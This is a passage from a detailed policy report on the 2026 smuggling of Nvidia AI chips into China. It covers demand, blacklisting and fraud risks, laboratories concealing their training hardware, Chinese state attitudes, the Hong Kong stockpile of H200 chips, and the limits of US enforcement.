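So far the evidence suggests that growing usage is offsetting the effect of more efficient models on demand for chips. Alibaba's losses on AI apps tripled in a year, partly because its Qwen app cost more to run even as models became more efficient. In a shortage, efficiency also does little to reduce purchases at first, because companies use the capacity it frees to serve customers they had been turning away. But WorkBuddy's fivefold growth cannot last, and once usage grows more slowly than efficiency improves, the argument that demand will fall will be much stronger.

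More efficient models could reduce demand for smuggled chips sooner than demand for chips in general. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, says Chinese chips now run efficient models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash well, and process far more tokens than the company expected a year ago. Tencent can therefore use Chinese chips to meet growing demand from users. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips, and Lau says the shortage of advanced chips may delay Tencent's next model.

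A laboratory can also save on training through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's worked answers instead of finding them through expensive trial and error. The laboratory still needs chips to train on those answers and to serve its users, and it has to do more of its own research if it wants to overtake the model it copies from. Distillation therefore probably reduces demand for chips most among companies that are content to stay behind the leaders.

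### If China decided to pursue artificial general intelligence

Grunewald and Aird saw some signs in 2023 that China's leaders were turning towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). A government that believed national power depended on AGI could pay $3 million for a server regardless of its rental income, and would probably tolerate more diplomatic trouble too.

China could afford to raise the three platforms' spending to the level of the four US companies, which would take almost $600 billion more a year, or roughly 3% of its economic output. But if smugglers could not buy more chips abroad, the extra money would mostly push up the price. The Chinese government could get around this by financing cloud companies in other countries that buy in bulk and do not need to make a profit. It could also spend the money on Huawei and Chinese chip factories, which would reduce smuggling in the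 long run but provide little computing power at first.

China's government approved fewer than half of the H200 chips that its leading laboratories asked for, which suggests that the country's leaders had not made such a decision by mid-2026. A government in a hurry to build artificial general intelligence would have had little reason to limit their purchases.

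## Costs other than money: reputation, reliability and diplomatic harm

A Chinese company that can afford a smuggled server may still decide against one because of what could go wrong. The US government might blacklist it, for instance, or the seller might disappear with the money. Grunewald and Aird count such harms "in expectation", which means that a harm matters in proportion to both its size and its likelihood:

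expected non-monetary cost = sum of (chance of each harm × size of that harm)

Suppose buying 1,000 smuggled servers adds one percentage point to the chance of a US blacklisting. If a blacklisting would cost a large internet company $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, or $100,000 per server. For a start-up that would lose $500 million, the expected cost is $5,000 per server. Both figures are small compared with an asking price of $3 million per server, but the large company's is 20 times the start-up's, which gives it more reason to have someone else buy the servers.

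Grunewald and Aird's examples mostly concerned harm to the Chinese state, but private traders and laboratories have risks of their own.

### What exposure costs a company

The most obvious risk for a Chinese AI company is being put on the US Entity List. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* explains that US suppliers need hard-to-get licences to sell to a listed company. Foreign banks and investors may also avoid a listed company, although the list itself only restricts exports. ByteDance, with its foreign loans and TikTok, has far more to lose from being listed than a start-up with few foreign customers.

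The threat of blacklisting was weak for much of 2026 because the US government had stopped adding companies to the Entity List. According to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a government committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and over 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the Bureau of Industry and Security made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. It made none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, when the old pace would have produced about seven rounds.

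Listing also gives the US government little additional leverage over organisations already on the list. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on a US blacklist still bought Nvidia chips.

Stricter export controls further weaken the threat of being listed, because a company can only lose access it has. In 2023 a listed company would have lost the right to buy H800s, which were nearly as good as any chip a smuggler could offer. By late 2026 it would have had less to lose, because few H200s were arriving under licence and BIS had begun to restrict renting chips abroad.

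Public accusations don't seem to have deterred Moonshot. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of acquiring GB300-equipped servers and of using GB300s in Thailand, Tom's Hardware reported. The Information later cited three people who said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model partly on Blackwell chips. Two of them said it was looking for more to prepare for the next generation.

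A laboratory can also leave the purchase to another company. According to financing documents that Moonshot disputes, the company rents Nvidia servers in China. Grunewald reports that the servers' owner distributes drones and that the owner's supplier was part of a business that sells alcohol online. Such companies probably have much less to fear from a US blacklist than a laboratory that wants foreign customers.

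### DeepSeek and the incentive to hide chips

A laboratory with smuggled chips has a good reason not to name them. DeepSeek is the best-known case, and people have argued about its chips since it released its V3 model in December 2024.

DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports that training the model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that by admitting it had H100s in its data centre, DeepSeek would have confessed to a breach of US law. DeepSeek therefore had an incentive to conceal any it used.

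The model's design supports DeepSeek's account. The analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with slow links, and an H800 differs from an H100 in its slower links. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s, but not that it had only H800s. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company also had at least 10,000 H100s.

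In early 2026, a senior US official made the more serious allegation that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove the technical signs that it had used them. Deccan Herald reports that the official would not say how the US government got this information. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised US export controls in general terms.

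Technical evidence followed in November in Will DePue's Unemployment Labs study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training a model, a developer fills it with random numbers, whose pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of that pattern remain after training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting values and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152.

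DePue found Blackwell fingerprints in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, and the matches are almost certainly not coincidences. In a search that large, the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation, but the strongest match for each model was between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

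But the fingerprint identifies the type of chip that generated the model's starting numbers, and the developer may have trained the model on a different type. It also can't show where the chip was. When DeepSeek trained V4, it could lawfully have rented Blackwells in Malaysia. Smuggling is the likelier explanation if reports that DeepSeek insists on training in China are correct. The argument about V3 remains unsettled because H800s and H100s leave the same fingerprint.

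DeepSeek's silence about its newer chips is weak evidence, because Hugging Face found that many developers don't disclose their hardware. The change in what DeepSeek and Moonshot disclose is slightly stronger evidence, because both named the H800 for earlier models, while DePue lists no such disclosure for their Blackwell models.

DePue's test will probably become less effective because laboratories now know about it and can generate a model's initial weights on a different processor with almost no effort.

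### Running a server without the manufacturer's help

Owners of smuggled servers can't safely make warranty claims, but it isn't clear how much else they lose out on. Someone who had helped place a large order told Grunewald and Aird that the buyer's only contact with Nvidia after the purchase was to get broken chips replaced.

If that is typical, we can roughly estimate the cost of the lack of support. If 5% of chips fail each year, a server with eight chips would need 1.6 replacements over four years. At $3 million per server, or $375,000 per chip, those replacements would cost $600,000, a fifth of the purchase price.

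Repairs are therefore worth a lot of effort. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware outlet, found independent Chinese workshops that salvage parts from dead circuit boards and modify banned GPUs by hand to give them more memory than Nvidia's own versions. Gamers Nexus describes them as ordinary repair shops that sometimes handle controlled chips. Their skills probably help owners of older cards more than owners of tightly packed B300 servers.

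Software is less of a problem because CUDA runs on smuggled chips too. Owners may have to do without help from Nvidia's engineers, which would be harder for a small company or university group than for a large laboratory with its own engineers.

Support also creates a risk for the seller. Grunewald and Aird thought a cloud company that kept declining help with installation and servicing might arouse suspicion, since its servers might no longer be there. They also raised the possibility that future chips could disable themselves unless they were verifiably in their rightful owner's possession. A smuggled chip could then suddenly become worthless, which would be much worse than having no warranty.

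### Fraud

Middlemen in Shenzhen spend much of their time trying to find out whether buyers and sellers are genuine. The middleman who told Caijing that he had gone two months without a sale had a backer who would deal only with buyers who first proved they had the money. Large companies that wanted to buy refused to provide proof because they had wasted so much time on sellers with nothing to sell.

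Owners stay hidden behind middlemen because they can't easily tell a buyer from a competitor or from somebody who might report them. Each extra middleman reduces the owner's risk but also makes it easier to cheat. Another trader told Caijing that he had helped a company order over 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million) worth of computer memory. The middleman emptied the Hong Kong account that had received the payment and left for another country. The buyer bore the loss because he had given the instruction to pay.

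A written contract offers little protection when prices are rising. The contract of 8 September 2026 for B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each set a penalty of 30% if the seller sold them to somebody else, on top of a refund with interest. Ignoring the interest, a seller gains by breaking such a contract when:

market price > 1.3 × contract price

Under this contract, the seller gains by breaking the deal if he can sell the server elsewhere for more than 13.4 million yuan. In September, servers available immediately were quoted at more than 15 million. A seller with a server in hand could have paid the penalty and still made about 1.6 million yuan more than by honoring the contract. Caijing adds that the penalty may be hard to enforce, because Chinese law gives little protection to contracts for goods of irregular origin.

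Fraud gives an advantage to buyers who already know a reliable seller and to sellers who expect repeat business. It hurts newcomers who want one or two servers the most. But smuggling doesn't necessarily fall when a buyer walks away from a suspicious deal, because if the server is real, the seller can sell it to somebody else.

### Relations with Washington and the transit countries

How much diplomatic harm smuggling does to the Chinese state depends on whether anyone can show that the state was involved. It can easily deny responsibility for smuggling by the private traders identified so far. Chips on the network of a state-owned company such as China Telecom are harder to explain, but they don't prove that the government arranged the purchase.

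The US government's accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot did not stop the US and Chinese governments from dealing with each other. On 24 September 2026, two months after the accusation against Moonshot, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, according to Caijing. Concern about relations had a more visible effect in Washington, where it delayed the Entity List additions. An expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if the reports were true, "a positive signal to help further stabilize bilateral ties".

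Transit countries have more to lose. Grunewald and Aird considered whether BIS might extend its controls to a country through which many chips were passing. They thought this would harm US relations with that country, and they expected smugglers who used many small shell companies to move elsewhere. BIS did extend its controls to transit countries with the five-country licences of November 2026.

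CSIS reports that Nvidia billed 18% of a year's revenue in Singapore but shipped only 2% there. Companies can lawfully use Singapore as a billing address for goods that go elsewhere, so the difference doesn't measure smuggling. Singaporean officials arrested three people in early 2025 for allegedly helping to smuggle AI chips to China. CSIS suggests that the government's tougher approach may have reflected fear of staying in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, whose members faced limits on chip imports.

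The fear of losing access to chips therefore seems to have influenced a transit country. Transit countries appear to have acted against traders, with little visible retaliation against China. A government in the region might also blame the United States for the new licences as readily as it blames China for the smuggling.

### Comparisons with Russia, Iran and North Korea

Earlier smuggling by or for other states suggests that the diplomatic harm is often bearable. In 2022, sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China supplied Russia with about $570 million worth of US chips despite sanctions. Grunewald and Aird saw little sign that this further harmed Russia's standing. They also cite a network that moved more than $65 million worth of sensitive chips to companies linked to the Russian military between 2008 and 2014.

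But Russia had little standing left to lose with the countries that imposed the sanctions, because it had invaded Ukraine in 2022, while China has much more. The better comparison may be between the Chinese sellers who supplied Russia and the Southeast Asian companies that supply China today. US administrations penalized the Chinese sellers by using the Entity List against networks that diverted goods to Russia, and CSIS notes that frequent updates to the list helped catch companies that changed their names. Much of that pressure ended when the updates stopped. According to Malay Mail (2026), a source told Reuters that some companies that officials had flagged but not listed supplied Russian drones later recovered in Poland.

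AI chips also have fewer suppliers than ordinary chips. A trader in ordinary chips who loses one supplier can turn to another, but Nvidia makes nearly all the AI chips that smugglers want. A trader in Malaysia who loses access to Nvidia's chips loses his business, and Nvidia can put a whole region's traders out of business by stopping shipments there. More money is also at stake. The Supermicro case alone involves an alleged $2.5 billion, more than four times Russia's purchases from China and Hong Kong in 2022.

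Iran and North Korea built their nuclear programmes with smuggled dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in breach of export controls and UN sanctions. Both countries suffered far more diplomatic harm than China has over AI chips, though mainly because of the weapons programmes rather than the smuggling. Grunewald and Aird thought that states might likewise support AI chip smuggling if they considered the chips important enough to national security.

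AI chips are in some ways easier to smuggle than nuclear goods. Radioactive material can injure the people who carry it, and border officials can detect it with sensors. AI servers have neither problem, although much of the equipment that nuclear smugglers move isn't radioactive either. However, nuclear smugglers had more suppliers to choose from. UN sanctions bind every member state, while the chip controls are only US rules, so other governments may see less wrong in breaking the chip controls.

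The nuclear cases show that a determined government will accept severe isolation, but China's government does not appear to treat AI chips as that high a priority. China also depends on foreign trade in a way North Korea never has.

### Do the costs fall as smuggling spreads?

Grunewald and Aird suggested that smuggling might damage reputations less as it became more common. This is plausible for an individual company. With four laboratories using Blackwell chips, none stands out, and the US government would find it awkward to punish only one. Several people Gamers Nexus interviewed used the Chinese saying "open one eye, close one eye", which means to turn a blind eye. A larger trade also gives repair shops enough broken chips to stay in business.

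Fraud has increased because high prices drew in many newcomers with no stock and no reputation to protect, and made it more profitable for sellers to break contracts.

Regional penalties also grow with the volume of smuggling. A few hundred smuggled chips a year would hardly have justified requiring licences for five countries. The threat of such a rule gives an individual trader little reason to hold back, because his own shipments barely affect whether BIS adopts it and much of the burden falls on honest buyers.

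Losing Nvidia as a supplier is the only non-financial penalty that has clearly changed the behavior of many companies, most of them outside China. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia rushed to respond when Nvidia limited their Chinese business. Nvidia's own reputation was also at risk, because it had sold Megaspeed at least $4.6 billion worth of servers, and Grunewald recounts that reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. It is hard to tell how much bad publicity contributed to the new limits, because Nvidia also expected tougher government rules.

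Inside China, these risks mostly affect who buys the chips and who uses them. A large internet company can rent smuggled servers from a data-centre builder that has much less to lose abroad, and the builder can pay an experienced trader to deal with the sellers. Each party takes the risks it can best bear, and the internet company still gets to use the chips.

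## Decisions within the Chinese party-state

The Chinese government wants the country's AI companies to keep up with their American rivals and to use Chinese chips. In 2026 it could not achieve both. Huawei needs large orders to pay for developing better chips, and customers who will find the faults in its software. Laboratories have little reason to place those orders or test that software if they can buy Nvidia's chips at the normal price. Without access to Nvidia, however, they have to train on weaker chips, which are in short supply.

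Grunewald and Aird thought that decisions within the party-state could push smuggling up or down. The conflict between these two aims helps explain why, since each can have either effect:

| Aim | Smuggling rises if officials | Smuggling falls if officials |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Block lawful imports and ignore smuggled chips | Seize smuggled chips as well |
| AI progress | Leave smugglers alone | Let in lawful chips |

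In 2026 the Chinese government mostly acted as described in the middle column. It held back hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States had agreed to sell, while expensive servers kept arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia.

### What each part of the government has done

Chinese officials considering the H200 worried that a flood of American chips could hold back China's own chip industry and that foreign chips could be a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times. The table lists actions by several public bodies. Reuters and the Financial Times reported most of the actions from 2025 and January 2026.

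| Body | Documented act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency | Decides on each H200 purchase case by case | Blocked nearly all H200s until summer 2026, then let in some |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for China | Keeps out lawful chips |
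| Customs | Stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports in autumn 2025, and in January 2026 told customs agents that H200s could not enter | Keeps out lawful chips and, at times, smuggled ones |
| Ministry of Commerce | Warned in May 2025 that helping to enforce US restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips could break Chinese law | Resists US controls |
| Governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips | Favours Chinese chips |
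| Universities with military ties | Bought or rented restricted Nvidia chips | Adds to demand for smuggled chips |

Reuters also reported in November 2025 that the central government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

The NDRC has both blocked and approved H200s, so a single agency has to balance the two aims. These acts therefore don't prove that the agencies disagree. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the chip industry and presumably favours Huawei, but its part in the H200 decisions is unclear. The Ministry of Commerce may see import approvals as something to trade for American concessions, but this is also a guess.

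Local governments probably have mixed motives. They gain from any data centre that brings investment, whatever chips it uses. Guizhou subsidises electricity for Chinese chips, but the former investment banker described by Caijing built a data centre there with H200, H100 and B300 servers. Nobody has reported whether provincial officials knew which servers it contained.

### The H200 between two governments

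President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US Treasury taking 25% of each sale. By May 2026 the US government had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com.

The Chinese government then stopped the trade. In May Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". In mid-July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped.

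By then the Chinese government had begun to change its position. In early July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, and officials wanted companies to run their finished models mainly on Chinese chips. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the plan was meant to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. The government has not published its reasons, but the conditions fit the analysts' explanation because they reserve Nvidia's chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst.

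The first sizeable H200 deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. US licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong.

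Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run 600,000 H200s. They would need about 750 megawatts at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the rate implied by the Supermicro case. For comparison, the equipment in all of Johor's data centres drew 900 megawatts in 2025.

Most of the chips have therefore stayed in storage. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from 6 November, cites two people who put the stockpile at about 600,000 H200s. Another source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Four such companies would account for all 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates had entered under licence.

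The numbers shrink at almost every step:

| Measure | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 each | 1 million |
| Stored in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 |
| Requested by Chinese companies, July 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Number the Chinese government was considering, July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
| On the mainland under licence by November 2026 | About 40,000 |

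The chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The US government had already agreed to the sale of chips of this kind, so by November the Chinese government was the main obstacle to lawful supply.

Chinese companies have also looked for lawful substitutes. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the US rules. At list price, the orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly three times what 400,000 H200s would cost at $31,000 each. Chinese regulators may object to these orders too, since in 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies to stop buying a similar card.

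### How an import limit feeds smuggling

The Chinese import limit affects smuggling in much the same way as a US export ban. It cuts off the lawful seller, and some customers buy the same chip from a smuggler instead.

Suppose a quarter of the H200s that companies requested in July and did not receive led them to buy a smuggled chip instead:

(400,000 − 40,000) × 0.25 = 90,000 chips

That is more than three times Grunewald and Aird's threshold for large-scale smuggling. The one-quarter share is an assumption, and it may be too high because many companies would rather rent chips or wait. But even at a 7% share, the import limit would create enough demand to pass the threshold.

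Prices rose, as one would expect. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. In 2025, an H200 server cost only slightly more in China than abroad, so smuggling one brought little profit. If the price abroad is still about $250,000, a smuggler could now lose 72% of his H200 servers and still break even.

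The US government loosened its H200 rule during that year, so tighter US restrictions on the chip can't explain the increase in its price. B300 servers also rose to several times their earlier price, even though the Chinese government had no licensed B300s to block. Stricter enforcement abroad and a general shortage of computing power probably pushed up both prices. The Chinese import limit kept 600,000 H200s from relieving that shortage, but how much of the price increase it caused is unknown.

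Smuggled chips hurt Huawei less than the same number of legally imported ones would. A laboratory that could buy an H200 for $31,000 might never try Huawei's Ascend chips. When a smuggled H200 costs over $100,000, only buyers who badly need Nvidia's chips will pay, and the rest have a reason to buy from Huawei. The import limit raises the price of Nvidia's chips as a very high tariff would, but the extra money goes to smugglers instead of the government. An official who cares about self-reliance therefore has less reason to stop smuggled chips than legal ones. There is no evidence that anyone in the Chinese government planned this.

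The stockpile could become a source of chips for the grey market. Hong Kong borders Shenzhen, where most of the known middlemen work. Just 5% of the stockpile would be 30,000 chips. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities had already been shipped through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some of those shipments may not be smuggling as this report defines it. A licensed buyer that brings its own H200s across the border without the NDRC's permission defies the Chinese government but may still comply with the US licence. If it sells them to a company without a licence, it also breaches US controls.

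### What Chinese law forbids

China does not enforce American export controls. Lawyers told the Financial Times in 2025 that companies may receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips in China as long as someone has paid the import taxes. In this view, the people who break American law are those who send the chips from abroad.

Smuggling is also a crime in China, but for ordinary goods the offence is evading import taxes. Article 153 of the Criminal Law generally applies to an individual who evades at least 100,000 yuan. The 13% value-added tax on a $550,000 B300 server is about 480,000 yuan. A trader can therefore go to prison in China for hiding one server from customs, but may commit no offence there by declaring it and paying the tax. The H200 has been a partial exception since January 2026, when customs told its agents not to let it in.

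Many importers seem to declare their servers. Juniewicz could find a gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records only because importers had declared the servers in China, and Nanos and colleagues' average prices also depend on declared imports. If these servers contained smuggled chips, as their price suggests, Chinese customs recorded their import. Chinese officials could have used their own data to make the same calculation as the American analysts.

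Customs has sometimes been stricter. In autumn 2025 it stepped up checks, looking first for chips Nvidia had designed for China, to make sure companies had stopped ordering them. The Financial Times reported that officers then extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones. The checks may have contributed to the rise in B300 prices that began around the end of the year. They did not stop the trade for long, as shown by the sharp rise in 2026 in the average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia.

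A Chinese official who seized a server only because it lacked a US licence would be enforcing US export controls that the Chinese government publicly opposes. The Ministry of Commerce has threatened companies that help to enforce other American chip restrictions. Customs could more easily justify a seizure on grounds of tax, security or import policy.

### State and military buyers

Some buyers are public institutions. A 2022 CSET study of Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, before the export ban, identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia and three other American companies. After the ban began, Reuters found dozens of tenders in which Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips.

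The purchases have continued. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a purchase in October 2026 by a university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (lasereye, 2026), a summary posted by a forum user, identifies the university as Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The US government first blacklisted it in 2001. The university paid a local supplier 874,700 yuan for two H200s, and during the year it signed five contracts to rent computing power from Chinese companies that had H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips.

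The university paid about 437,000 yuan per chip. Eight chips at that price would cost 3.5 million yuan, but sellers were asking more than 6 million for a complete server by the end of the month. The server's other parts explain some of the difference, but the purchase is another sign that asking prices overstate what buyers pay.

CNN counted at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. According to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), two of them have known military ties and had reported purchases within the last few months.

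These records are better evidence about the state's attitude than about the size of the trade. A public university that publishes its purchase of a restricted chip evidently doesn't expect trouble from Chinese authorities. But the quantities are tiny, and a military project with a large budget would probably not announce its purchases. The records also suggest that Northwestern Polytechnical had no special channel for these two chips, because it went to a local reseller, as a private company would.

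The chips found on China Telecom's network are weaker evidence, because the company may not own them. Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 B300s through systems that monitor the network. According to Tom's Hardware, Lava could not say where the chips were. China Telecom sells internet connections and data-centre space to other companies, so the chips could belong to a customer, and they might not be on the mainland. If China Telecom does own them, they are a small addition to the 8,192 Ascend chips on which it trained its own large model.

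In November 2026, Bloomberg reported a larger find: two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a huge data centre in Shanghai. The site has ties to Alice Huang, a former managing director of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300s to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A site of that size needs land and a large power supply, so local officials must have known about the building, though not necessarily about the chips inside.

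### Suppression, indifference, tolerance or sponsorship

The Chinese state could take one of four attitudes to smuggling. It could try to stop it, pay no attention to it, knowingly leave it alone, or organise and fund it. Each would produce a different kind of trade:

| Stance | Volume | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Small, and lower after each crackdown | Small hidden shipments, no open selling, arrests inside China |
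| Indifference | Follows prices and foreign enforcement | Many private traders who sell openly |
| Tolerance | Large, with dips when officials have a reason to tighten | Private traders who sell openly, and public institutions among the buyers |
| Sponsorship | Large even when smuggling makes a loss | A few well-funded operations that supply priority users first |

The evidence gives the least support to the idea that Chinese authorities are suppressing chip smuggling. Sellers advertised controlled chips on Chinese websites in 2024, and in 2026 dozens of middlemen gathered in and around a Shenzhen hotel to look for B300 chips. The best-known arrests and charges have come from the United States, Singapore and Taiwan.

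Indifference and tolerance are harder to tell apart, because in both cases officials usually do nothing. Officials are tolerating the trade only if they know about it and could act against it. The best evidence that they know and can act is the customs checks of autumn 2025, when officers reportedly looked for smuggled chips. The Chinese government has also shown that it can keep out H200s, at least when they arrive openly under licence. Since it still lets in billions of dollars' worth of suspiciously expensive servers, it is probably choosing to do so, though the choice may be passive, with each agency leaving the problem to another.

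#### The case for sponsorship

Most known smugglers are private traders who want to make money, whereas a state-backed operation could sell at cost.

But if the state sponsored Alice Huang's network, it could have sponsored a large share of all smuggling, even though nearly every smuggler was working for himself. The Information reported that she helped bring in about 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*. Measured in computing power, that is a little over a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, although some of the chips may have arrived later.

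A new indictment makes that network look larger. On 8 December 2026 US prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, in the Supermicro case. Shao allegedly worked on behalf of Megaspeed, financed the purchase of servers and helped arrange their shipment to China (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). The indictment connects the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which together account for nearly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database. If Epoch AI counted some of the same chips in both cases, its estimate of diverted chips is too high.

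Several pieces of evidence point towards the state:

- The New York Times alleges that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, recruited Alice Huang. *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, says her reported tasks were to learn about Nvidia's best hardware and to build a relationship with Jensen Huang that might help Beijing get restricted chips.
- US intelligence says several other current and former Megaspeed executives were in contact with the same ministry, as Kurunç (2026), in *Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China’s Spy Agency, NYT Says*, relays.
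- Corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a web of companies, according to Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*.
- Prosecutors say Shao owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. They also allege that some of the diverted servers went to customers with military ties, The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports.

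William George, who investigates trade data, told CNN that it was "incredibly hard to look at this and not see a Chinese state-sponsored network".

The evidence is weaker than George suggests. The Chinese government denies that Alice Huang was a spy, according to The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026), and US prosecutors have not charged her. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs found insufficient evidence that she committed offences connected with Megaspeed's server purchases, but barred her from returning because she had given inaccurate information about her role at the company. The ministry's other investigations continue, according to Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

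Contact with the Ministry of State Security is also weaker evidence of state sponsorship than it sounds. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, and the ministry would take an interest in any company buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, whoever had founded it. Past state investment is common among Chinese technology companies. The contact and the investment are both more likely if the state sponsored Megaspeed, but they would not be surprising if it only took an interest in a successful private business. The messages in the indictment sound commercial. In April 2025, for example, a Supermicro co-founder allegedly thanked Shao "for bringing big business".

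The stockpile of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is a further reason to doubt that the central government was running a general smuggling campaign in 2026. If it had badly wanted more Nvidia chips, it could have approved these, at ordinary prices and without diplomatic risk. This argument doesn't apply to Blackwell chips, which the United States would not license, or to blacklisted military institutions, which could not expect licences even for H200s. The stockpile is also little evidence about 2023 to 2025, when there were no licensed H200s to approve.

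The state is therefore best described as having tolerated most of the trade, though it may have sponsored the Megaspeed network. Both can be true, because a spy agency may help one supplier while customs leaves the others alone and the NDRC tries to protect Huawei.

The source of Shao's money could help to settle whether the state sponsored Megaspeed. If state banks or agencies provided it on easy terms, and the servers went to chosen users at cost, the state was probably a sponsor. If private investors provided it and the servers went to the highest bidders, Megaspeed's trade resembled that of the middlemen in Shenzhen, but on a much larger scale.

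In their forecast for 2025, Grunewald and Aird assumed that the Chinese state would at least tacitly approve of smuggling. Tolerance meets that condition, so a lack of official support can't excuse the low forecast.

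## Enforcement by the United States and transit countries

Chinese authorities mostly leave chip smugglers alone, so the risk of punishment comes from the United States and the countries that the chips pass through. Enforcement there raises the lowest price at which smuggling is worthwhile in three ways. Seizures of servers raise the loss rate, and prosecutions raise the expected penalties. Distributors who fear trouble may also refuse to sell to smugglers, who then have to pay more for a server or build a more convincing front company, which raises the price abroad or the handling costs.

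At late 2026 prices, a smuggler could lose four out of five B300 servers and still make a profit, so seizures would have to be very frequent to deter smuggling. Refusals to sell can do more, because a smuggler who can't find a seller earns nothing, however high the price in China.

### What a smuggler stands to lose

The official in charge of export enforcement at BIS, Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that the fines are too low to deter violators. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the unlawful transaction, whichever is higher. For a $550,000 B300 server that comes to $1.1 million. A smuggler who was certain to pay it on every server would still make $1.35 million on each one at December's asking price:

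$3 million − $550,000 − $1.1 million = $1.35 million

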